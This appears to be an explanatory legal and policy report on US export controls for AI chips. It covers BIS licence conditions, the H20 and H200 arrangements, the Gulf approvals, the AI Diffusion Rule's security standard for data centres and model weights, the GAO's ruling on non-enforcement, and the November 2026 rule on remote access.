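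Congress replaced these stopgap measures with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. It also repealed most of the 1979 act, which had expired 17 years earlier. The repeal could have cast doubt on every licence and rule issued in the meantime, so Congress included a savings clause, now section 4826 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Regulations, orders, licences and other administrative actions in force on August 13, 2018, stayed in force on their existing terms until officials changed or revoked them under the new act. Pending cases and licence applications also continued.

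This clause covers rules and orders, so it is far broader than the DPA's, which covers contracts, guarantees and commitments. If the DPA's sunset section had used wording like the 2018 act's, it would have kept a BIS reporting order in force through the lapse, and most of the argument over section 705 would have been unnecessary. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 2018 act replaced an older export statute and Congress could carry the old rules over to it, while no new statute was in place during the DPA lapse. But Congress could still have provided for orders to continue for a fixed period.

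The 2018 defence policy act contained the permanent export control statute and, according to the U.S. Code, also renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) until September 2025. A chip licence condition imposed today therefore rests on a statute with no expiry date, while a demand for information about domestic training runs would rest on the DPA, which Congress has had to extend three times since November 2025.

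### What the general savings statute adds

Some liabilities survive the end of a statute even when it has no savings clause of its own. Under the old common-law rule, repealing a criminal statute ended every unfinished prosecution under it, because there was no longer a law to enforce. Congress reversed this rule for repeals in 1871 and for expired temporary statutes in 1944. Both changes are now in section 109 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, which preserves any penalty, forfeiture or liability incurred before the statute ended, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

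The general savings statute preserves liability only for breaches committed before a law expires. If a company had failed to file a report due in July 2025, the government could still have prosecuted it in October, after the DPA lapsed. But neither that statute nor section 706 of the DPA, which saves lawsuits and prosecutions over earlier breaches in similar terms, would have extended the duty to cover a report due in October.

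Section 109 also refers only to statutes, not to constitutional amendments, regulations or executive orders. In *United States v. Chambers* (1934), the Supreme Court ended pending Prohibition cases because the public had repealed Prohibition through a constitutional amendment, and the savings statute covered only repeals by Congress. When a regulation or executive order is revoked, whether liability for earlier breaches survives depends on whether the statute underneath still exists. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the government had revoked a wartime price regulation before charging meat sellers with breaking it. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead because the statute that made the breach a crime was still in force.

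The same reasoning would apply to the 2023 order. The penalty for ignoring the BIS survey came from section 705 rather than the order itself, and that section was in force when Trump revoked the order. A company that wilfully refused to answer in 2024 could therefore, in principle, have been prosecuted in 2025 for breaching a duty that no longer applied to anyone.

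## How do conditions on a chip export licence bind, and when do they stop?

Although chip export licences rest on a permanent statute, their conditions may never take effect, or may end early. A condition on how a buyer uses a chip applies only once the chip has shipped, and it normally ends if the chip stops needing a licence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved almost 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers, on terms that Nvidia called strict. But BIS's records from May 2026 marked those chips as not shipped.

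### How BIS sets a condition

Exporters need a licence when the Export Administration Regulations restrict a product for a particular destination, buyer or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security usually announces such restrictions in a published rule, but the government can also impose one by notifying a single company. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 chip in China now required a licence. Nvidia had made the H20 less powerful than its best chips to comply with earlier limits. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia put the resulting charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion.

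The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licences, gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application, and each has 30 days to recommend refusal or approval, with or without conditions. The 90-day clock can stop while BIS asks the applicant to accept proposed conditions. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The procedure therefore leaves room for bargaining, and an exporter with a large order waiting has a strong reason to accept the conditions.

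The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach both conditions and riders to a licence, but only conditions create duties. According to BIS guidance, breaking a condition violates the Export Administration Regulations and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. A rider only clarifies or reminds, although an exporter who has received one cannot easily claim ignorance of the rules it mentions. The guidance also warns that vague applications lead to more conditions. An applicant who writes "including but not limited to" seems undecided about the deal, so officials add restrictions to cover the uses the applicant might have in mind.

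BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants a licence. If one of them was false or hid an important fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it, and every shipment under it counts as an unlicensed export.

### Who has to comply

The exporter normally holds the licence and is responsible for all its terms except those directed at other parties. It must send those parties their conditions in writing and, where the licence requires it, obtain their written acknowledgement. A foreign buyer named on the licence must comply with the conditions directed at it. BIS may find it difficult to collect a fine from a company in Shenzhen or Riyadh, but it can also refuse to license any more chips for that company, which may concern the company more than a fine.

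The EAR do not automatically transfer a licence's reporting duty to someone who acquires the chips later. Suppose the hypothetical operator with 20,000 H100s runs its data centre abroad, under a licence that requires it to guard model weights and report every quarter. In the second year it sells the machines to another local firm. Unless the licence allows resale, the operator needs BIS's permission, and BIS can make the new owner accept the same duties. If the operator sells without asking, the government has a case against the operator, but the new owner never agreed to send reports. The EAR still restrict where the new owner can send the chips.

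### What ends a condition

A licence generally runs for four years, though BIS can extend it for a project that takes longer. Expiry ends the right to ship, but nothing in the licensing rules also ends the conditions on chips already delivered. The better reading is therefore that those conditions continue unless the licence sets an end date. A buyer could argue that a condition cannot outlast its licence, but that would let any buyer whose chips worked for longer than the licence term escape its duties by waiting for it to expire.

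Under the rules, licence conditions end when BIS removes a control. If the chips no longer need a licence, or qualify for a standing exemption, exporters who shipped under conditions and foreign buyers who agreed to them are "no longer bound by these conditions". Any condition that would also have applied to an unlicensed export still binds them. The government can still punish earlier violations, as it could in *United States v. Hark*.

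This termination clause is the main weakness of licence conditions as a safety measure. BIS might stop requiring a licence because a chip has become ordinary or because a foreign government has negotiated better access. In either case, the operator in the example could stop sending quarterly reports that day, even though its 20,000 chips would be running as before and BIS might not have decided that the reports were unnecessary.

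BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and it can order the return of a shipment already on its way. Officials can therefore drop a condition as easily as they can tighten one, and outsiders would probably never learn of the change. Export rules can change almost as quickly, since BIS does not have to invite public comment before issuing them.

It is harder to judge how often BIS checks compliance after delivery. Legis1 reported that at a House hearing in July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, called its enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million. A small unit can notice a missing quarterly report, but it would struggle to detect that a customer was using chips in a data centre abroad for a purpose the licence ruled out.

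### The 15% payment on H20 sales

The government began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025, four months after it started requiring them, and expected 15% of the revenue in return. On Nvidia's earnings call that month, Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, confirmed the "expectation" but said the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", according to Fortune. Nvidia later warned investors about the risks of such a request.

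The payment was therefore legally weaker than an ordinary licence condition, and the government would have found it hard to sue for the money because no published rule required anyone to pay. Its practical leverage was the power to revoke licences without notice and refuse new ones, which may have been enough to secure payment.

The government's power to charge for export licences at all is also in serious doubt. The Constitution forbids taxes or duties on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value as it applied to exports. The government called the charge a fee for harbour services, but the Court found that a cargo's value was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the harbour. A 15% share of revenue has even less to do with the cost of reviewing an application.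 The Export Control Reform Act also bars fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

The arrangement looks unlawful on balance, because the ban on licence fees would mean little if officials could avoid it by refusing licences until applicants volunteered to pay. The best defence is that the companies agreed to it. On this view, the government had no duty to approve the sales, and Nvidia and AMD offered a share of the proceeds to change its mind, so the payment differs from a tax that every exporter owes. A court might never have had to decide, because Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue and both risked losing their licences if they did.

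The Chinese government restricted purchases of the H20, and Nvidia reported that it could not sell its inventory, so there was little revenue to share.

### The January 2026 terms for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced a 25% fee for the H200. The fee also applied to AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the security terms were still unclear a month later, and that neither Commerce nor the White House would describe them to reporters.

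BIS published a rule on January 15, 2026. It covers chips with less than 21,000 units of total processing performance and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Exporters still need a licence for every sale. If they supply nine certifications, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the application case by case, and if they do not, it presumes refusal. The main requirements are:

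- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with American headquarters must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of a chip model exported to China or Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers since that model went on sale.
- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.
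- **Customer screening.** The buyer must describe how it will keep military users and other barred parties from renting the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.
- **Model weights.** A buyer that rents out computing may not pass weights trained on the chips to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

For each chip model, the volume limit caps exports to China at half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. To export all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May, Nvidia and AMD together would have needed to sell about 1.76 million to American customers.

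Some of these terms are checked at a single moment. The exporter proves its American sales when it applies, and the laboratory tests each shipment before it leaves. Other terms are promises about the future, such as the one about model weights, which matters mostly after delivery, when the exporter no longer has the chips. If a buyer kept that promise for a year and then broke it, the exporter's original statement might still have been true when made. BIS would have a much stronger case if it had also written the promise into the licence as a condition on the buyer, but only the licence itself would show whether it had.

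BIS also expected the paperwork to take little time, forecasting 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. That might be enough to fill in a form, but hardly enough to gather sales data and a foreign buyer's screening procedures.

The rule does not mention Trump's 25% fee. The government collects the money through a tariff instead, and the licence terms ensure that the tariff applies. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal for chips sent to China from other countries, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. The chips therefore have to enter the United States for testing, and on entry they incur a 25% tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports on national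 security grounds.

A tariff has a firmer legal basis than an unwritten expectation, and the Constitution's ban on export taxes does not cover imports. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is an export tax in practice, because the chips enter the country only to be exported. The tariff would also no longer apply if BIS let exporters test their chips in Taiwan and ship them from there.

### What happened to the 879,868 chips

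On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's records of these applications. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the tables, dated May 11, 2026, label the sales "Approved, not shipped".

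BIS was probably also applying an unpublished ceiling of 75,000 chips per supplier and buyer. The January rule contains no such limit, but the figure appears seven times in the records, three times for Nvidia's buyers and four times for AMD's. Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent.

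An export licence permits a sale but does not require one. Conditions that require a Chinese buyer to guard the chips and screen remote customers have no practical effect until the chips ship. If the licence goes unused, the exporter has very little to do except keep it on file, which the EAR require for licences "used or unused, valid or expired". The exporter also remains liable for any false statement in its application. BIS said in 2023 that exporters do not fully use a substantial number of their licences, according to VnExpress' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*.

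The government may still learn about the buyer from a sale that falls through, because an application can include the buyer's screening procedures and list of remote users. But BIS also accepts a commitment to supply the certifications before export, so an exporter can put off some of the paperwork until a sale looks likely.

Some chips did ship, despite the label in the May records. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs officers valued those chips at their sale price, the tariff came to $600 million. On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

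The Chinese government had a large part in this. It wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, and it withheld approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Most of them had probably not yet counted as sales, because Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion would work out to $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs.

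American licence rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips in a Hong Kong warehouse that left the United States under a licence have already been exported, and the exporter has to honour the licence's terms. Those terms include duties to secure a data centre and screen its users, which have no practical effect while the chips are in boxes. Officials in Beijing decided when those duties would take effect in practice.

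A Chinese company cannot misuse an H200 it never receives, so not every unshipped chip is a failure of American policy. But the United States loses what the licence conditions might have achieved more widely, because a company that trains its models on Chinese chips does not have to give BIS a list of users or promise anything about its weights.

### The Gulf approvals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced American chips since 2023. That requirement stayed in force when Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The law firm O'Melveny noted this in *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) and expected country-by-country negotiations to follow.

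In November 2025, Commerce approved sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Commerce said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. In a May 2025 agreement with the United States, the UAE had also promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

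The public knows roughly what kinds of duty these deals involve, but Commerce did not publish a security standard, a reporting schedule or a penalty for a late investment. According to Nvidia's August 2026 report, some of the company's licences have been temporary, and some have imposed "burdensome conditions" on how customers install, maintain and use the chips. The government has also used conditions to limit foreign companies' ability to rent out very large clusters. Nvidia did not identify the countries or customers concerned.

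Without the documents, it is unclear who could enforce the investment promise. If BIS wrote it into a licence, breaking it would violate the EAR. If it appears only in the agreement between the two governments, American officials could respond to a breach by refusing later licences, but the chips already delivered would stay where they are. If a future administration exempted the UAE from the 2023 licence requirement, G42's security conditions would normally end under the termination clause, unless the exemption set its own terms.

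Two Democrats in Congress, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, objected to the deals themselves. They valued the exports at about $1 billion and criticised the two countries' human rights records and close ties with China, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Meeks' office. Strict conditions might address the concern about China, but the public cannot read the conditions and so cannot judge them.

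### The rule that Commerce withdrew

In early 2026 Commerce came close to writing terms like these into a general rule. On February 26 it sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review as a final rule, not a proposal, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Under the plan, foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more, according to Freifeld of Reuters.

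The plan's high threshold would have limited its reach. G42 and Humain were each approved for 35,000 chips, so neither approval would have met the threshold alone. As Freifeld described it, the plan also joined investment and security with "or", which suggests that a country might have been able to offer money instead of safeguards. A final version could have ruled that out.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, 15 days after submitting it, and gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld that people in the administration probably disagreed about how to combine AI dominance with national security. A week earlier, Commerce had publicly called Biden's framework, which the draft was meant to replace, "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous," but people who knew the draft thought it seemed quite burdensome too. The draft created no duties because Commerce never issued it as a rule. Commerce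 kept negotiating terms with individual buyers until its narrower November 2026 rule, and still does for many sales.

### Should BIS negotiate terms for each sale?

Case-by-case terms let officials respond to facts a general rule could not anticipate. A bank that wants 500 chips poses a different risk from a cloud company that wants 50,000 and rents them out to anyone. Officials can set a volume for each buyer, watch what happens and offer more next time. BIS's apparent ceiling of 75,000 chips worked this way, holding Tencent to about a sixth of what Nvidia had requested from its own stock. Negotiation can also bring in investment, which the UAE would have had less reason to promise if a published rule had already entitled it to the chips.

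Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, has criticised using export controls as a bargaining chip in diplomacy, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity*. Her objection has some force, because the H20 arrangement involved a payment unrelated to who used the chips. In a summary of its China licensing data, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had earlier called another approach "more durable and effective" than focusing solely on particular companies and case-by-case reviews.

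Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats similar buyers alike. According to BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), the Export Control Reform Act protects licensing information from disclosure, but BIS shares it with the leaders of the relevant congressional committees when they ask. Some of this secrecy is justified, because applications contain prices, quantities and customers' plans that rivals would like to see. These reasons do not apply to a standard security clause, which BIS could publish without naming anyone.

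Mast's release shows that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approvals, although the Pentagon lists each of them as a Chinese military company. The January rule excludes "military end users", but the EAR defines that term separately, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting the EAR definition. BIS may have had a sound reason for every approval, but it had not explained any of them in public. The committee also said that Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries it considered possible fronts for smuggling. If even one of them is a front, a buyer's promises about security would offer much less protection, because the chips might never reach that buyer.

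Some in Congress want to review such sales before they happen. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip exports to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would require the administration to notify lawmakers before exports go ahead. Congress could then object while BIS could still change the terms, whereas the public saw the H200 records six months after BIS had compiled them.

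## What became of the AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements?

The unpublished terms in the Gulf licences had a public predecessor in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule set a detailed security standard for data centres abroad and offered large numbers of chips to companies that met it. On May 13, two days before exporters had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced the standard against anyone, and Commerce repealed most of the rule's text in November 2026.

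### What the rule offered in return for security

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then eased that requirement for some countries. Companies from 18 countries that BIS considered low-risk, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence once they had certified how they would use the chips. For China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS went on presuming refusal. Every other country, from Poland to Brazil, received a quota for 2025 to 2027:

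790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A country that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice its quota, and a buyer of no more than about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence. BIS expected the quotas to "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validated end user (VEU) status, which allowed much larger purchases. The quotas were therefore partly an incentive for buyers to seek VEU status and accept the duties that came with it.

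BIS had opened VEU status to data centres three months earlier, in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The 2025 rule split the status into two types. A "universal" VEU had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 countries, and one approval let it build almost anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. A "national" VEU could be headquartered in most other places but needed separate approval for each country where it operated. Its allowance in each country began at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. The 2027 figure was more than six times the quota for a whole country, and none of the allowance counted against that quota.

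If the hypothetical operator had put its 20,000 H100s in Poland, they would have used 40% of the Polish quota, and every other large Polish buyer would have competed for the rest. As a national VEU, the operator would have had room for twice as many chips from the start. But a Polish company's national status also depended on an arrangement between the US and Polish governments. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the status even if the company had met every security term.

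### What a data centre had to do

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the terms, which ran to 19 paragraphs. A VEU had to meet the physical and computer security requirements of FedRAMP High, the standard that cloud companies must meet to hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rule also set requirements for the building, including "No windows permitted in server core areas". The operator needed "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering", and either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

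Stricter terms covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The operator had to keep them on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations". It also had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send out, and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could use a connection to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. For weights that fill one terabyte, that works out at:

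10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds = about 63,000 bytes per second

A slow home internet connection is faster than that. Most connections would therefore have needed the narrow interface unless the operator deliberately throttled them.

The personnel rules mainly concerned China. Operators were to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The validated end user (VEU), its parent companies and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to those countries' militaries. The VEU also had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain.

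BIS also barred a universal VEU from placing "more than 25% of its total AI computing power" outside the United States and the 18 countries, or more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 of those outside the 18 countries and at most 70,000 in India, for example.

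Twice a year, each VEU had to tell BIS how many chips it had at each site, and national VEUs also had to list their customers. All VEUs had to keep records for five years, admit inspectors and report their own breaches. A company that broke the terms could lose its status and be refused further chips.

BIS gave companies an extra eight months, until January 15, 2026, to meet the requirements on data centre security, model weights and staff vetting. So the most demanding parts of the standard were not yet due when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025.

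### The control on model weights

The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time, through a new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold also used in Biden's 2023 order. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would apply a presumption of refusal if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 countries.

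Developers from those countries could still store their weights abroad without a licence, except in Macau or an embargoed country, if the site met the requirements in the same three security paragraphs that applied to a VEU's data centre. This condition applied whether or not the site's owner wanted VEU status, so it was closer to a general legal requirement than the other security terms were. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad in facilities using controlled American chips.

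Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS also planned to release closed models from control as open ones improved. If a developer published a model that matched one trained with 10^27 operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence. This made sense, because guarding weights does little good when anyone can download an equally capable model. But it also meant that open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, would partly determine how many American models the security duty covered.

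### How Commerce ended the rule without repealing it

On May 13, 2025, Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release and said it had told enforcement staff not to apply it. It promised a formal repeal in the Federal Register and, later, a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). BIS (2025) listed the repeal on the government's agenda of planned rules that year. But the full rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026.

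The security terms stopped mattering at once. A Polish buyer would have accepted guards, audits and inspections only because it needed BIS's permission to get a large number of chips. Once BIS stopped requiring permission for Poland, the buyer had no reason to seek VEU status. That status still had some use in countries such as the UAE, where the 2023 licence requirement still applied, but Commerce chose to negotiate with buyers there individually.

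Commerce had a reasonable case for acting quickly, because exporters were two days from having to comply with a rule that the administration intended to scrap, and compliance would have wasted their money. But Commerce could have achieved the same result by publishing a short rule that postponed the compliance date. Such a rule could have taken effect on the day of publication, as the eventual repeal did. BIS may have delayed the repeal because it wanted to keep parts of the rule and had not decided what should replace the rest. The draft it withdrew in March 2026 suggests that this decision was difficult.

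### Why GAO called the press release a rule

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send every new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject the rule. GAO issued its decision, B-337935, on May 12, 2026, a year after the press release.

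GAO first separated the planned repeal of the rule from the decision to stop enforcing it. Commerce had published two versions of the press release. In one, it said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO accepted this because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, and concluded that there was not yet a repeal for Congress to review.

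The decision not to enforce was already complete, so GAO asked whether it met the legal definition of a rule. The act uses the definition in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. Broadly, a rule is an agency statement that applies to future conduct and carries out, interprets or sets law or policy. Commerce's announcement met this definition because it applied to every exporter from that day on and reversed the previous administration's policy.

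Commerce objected that the announcement was not a final action. It relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it planned to use its discretion. GAO answered that the test determines when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress can review a rule. It also found that the instruction to staff was not provisional, since Commerce had not issued a draft, asked for comments or described any further step.

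The act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, and Commerce also argued along these lines. It cited two immigration policies that GAO had found were not covered by the act: a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, and the end of a programme that returned migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending. GAO replied that neither policy had changed anyone's underlying legal rights or duties, whereas Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting requirements for a whole industry. GAO saw a closer parallel in a case from January 2026, in which it had treated a regulator's press statement as a rule. The statement told certain credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees.

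Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". A policy with that effect is hard to describe as an internal matter, and GAO's conclusion seems right. An agency with limited staff has to choose which violations to pursue, but Commerce had announced in advance that it would not pursue any.

### Why the decision revived nothing

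If the press release was a rule that Commerce had never submitted to Congress, it could not lawfully take effect, and exporters should have been complying with the Diffusion Rule all along. But GAO advises Congress and cannot make an agency enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. If it had, Congress could have passed a resolution rejecting the policy, but Trump would have had to sign it or Congress would have had to override his veto. Even then, BIS could have decided case by case not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

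Exporters did face some legal risk. Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A company that shipped chips to Poland without a licence in June 2025 could therefore face a penalty until June 2030, during the next president's term. Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars people from selling, financing or servicing goods they know were exported illegally. A bank that financed the data centre or a firm that maintained its machines could therefore be at risk too.

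The formal repeal may not have removed this risk, because the statute behind the rule is still in force, as it was in *United States v. Hark*. But a prosecutor would struggle to persuade a court to punish a company for relying on Commerce's own public announcement. The risk was probably small for any single shipment, though a cautious bank might have asked about it.

Until November 2026, the rule was still in place, and a new Commerce secretary could have revived the whole security standard by withdrawing the instruction to staff not to enforce it, perhaps with a few months' notice. Reviving the standard now would require a new rule.

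### The gap for rented computing

Non-enforcement also left open a gap that the Diffusion Rule would have narrowed. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that data centres could therefore give customers remote access to chips even where exporting them would have required a licence. For example, a Chinese company could rent access in Malaysia to an H100 that it was not able to buy.

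The 2009 opinion made some sense at the time, because export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and someone who rents a remote computer receives only the results of its calculations. But for a company training an AI model, those results include the model's weights, which are the main reason it wants the chips.

The Diffusion Rule regulated the rental of computing power mainly through conditions. A VEU needed BIS's agreement to train one of the most advanced closed models for a customer from outside the United States and the 18 countries, and companies in the 18 countries had to promise something similar when they bought chips without a licence. The rule also warned cloud providers that helping a foreign customer train such a model could lead to an illegal export of its weights. Data centres could still let customers use finished models, because BIS chose not to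 restrict this. A separate rule for cloud companies, which the Biden administration did not finish, would have helped BIS see who was renting computing power.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

The replacement rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of the accompanying provisions, including the control on model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the new rule's Federal Register citation.

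Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. One is a licence exception that lets chip companies send their products to private factories and warehouses in most countries during manufacturing. The other lets BIS regulate advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. Without this second provision, the new controls would miss many advanced AI chips, because TSMC makes most such chips in Taiwan.

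BIS also restored the older licence requirements for countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The main change was a new licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies from China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The requirement covers the chips, not their rental. BIS reviews applications case by case and expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

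The threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model at a single unlicensed site. At 40% use, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 330 million seconds, or more than 10 years

Renting from ten sites would shorten this to about a year, but networking them to work together could make them "linked data centres", which BIS counts as a single data centre. The threshold allows plenty of computing power for training smaller models and running finished ones.

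The requirement also covers chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre starts with European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS requires its owner or operator to get a licence for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Someone who bought the hypothetical operator's machines would not automatically inherit its duty to report under an ordinary licence, but would need a licence for the new use under the November rule because the regulation itself requires one.

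BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, from the rule because it did not consider them the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. The rule also appears to leave out chips that stay in the United States, because its purpose is to control overseas data centres. A Chinese company could still rent those chips without anyone exporting anything.

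### The transition terms

A data centre that was already renting more than 12 million TPP to such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. BIS can take 90 days to process an application, so even a company that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the deadline arrives.

Data centres that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS may refuse them more chips. It is less clear whether BIS could also punish them for past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on the legality of some earlier arrangements significant but contestable. The companies could cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which they had good reason to rely on.

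Exporters also received a conditional 30-day period, ending December 19, 2026, for shipments already in transit when the rule took effect. The Diffusion Rule had a similar provision. Neither rule needed much text on existing duties under the VEU terms, because BIS had never required anyone to carry them out.

### Which security duties have a successor

Only some of the 2025 duties have an equivalent in the current rules:

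| Duty in the Diffusion Rule | Closest successor | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict training for foreign cloud customers | Licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese and similar customers | Customers from other countries, and rentals below 12 million TPP |
| Screen customers | Ownership checks in the November 2026 rule, and screening under the January 2026 terms for China | A regular customer list for BIS |
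| Report where chips are | Exporters' reports on exempt shipments to the five added countries | A regular count by site from the data centre itself |
| Guard the building and its computers | Terms in individual licences, mostly secret | A published standard and a yearly outside assessment |
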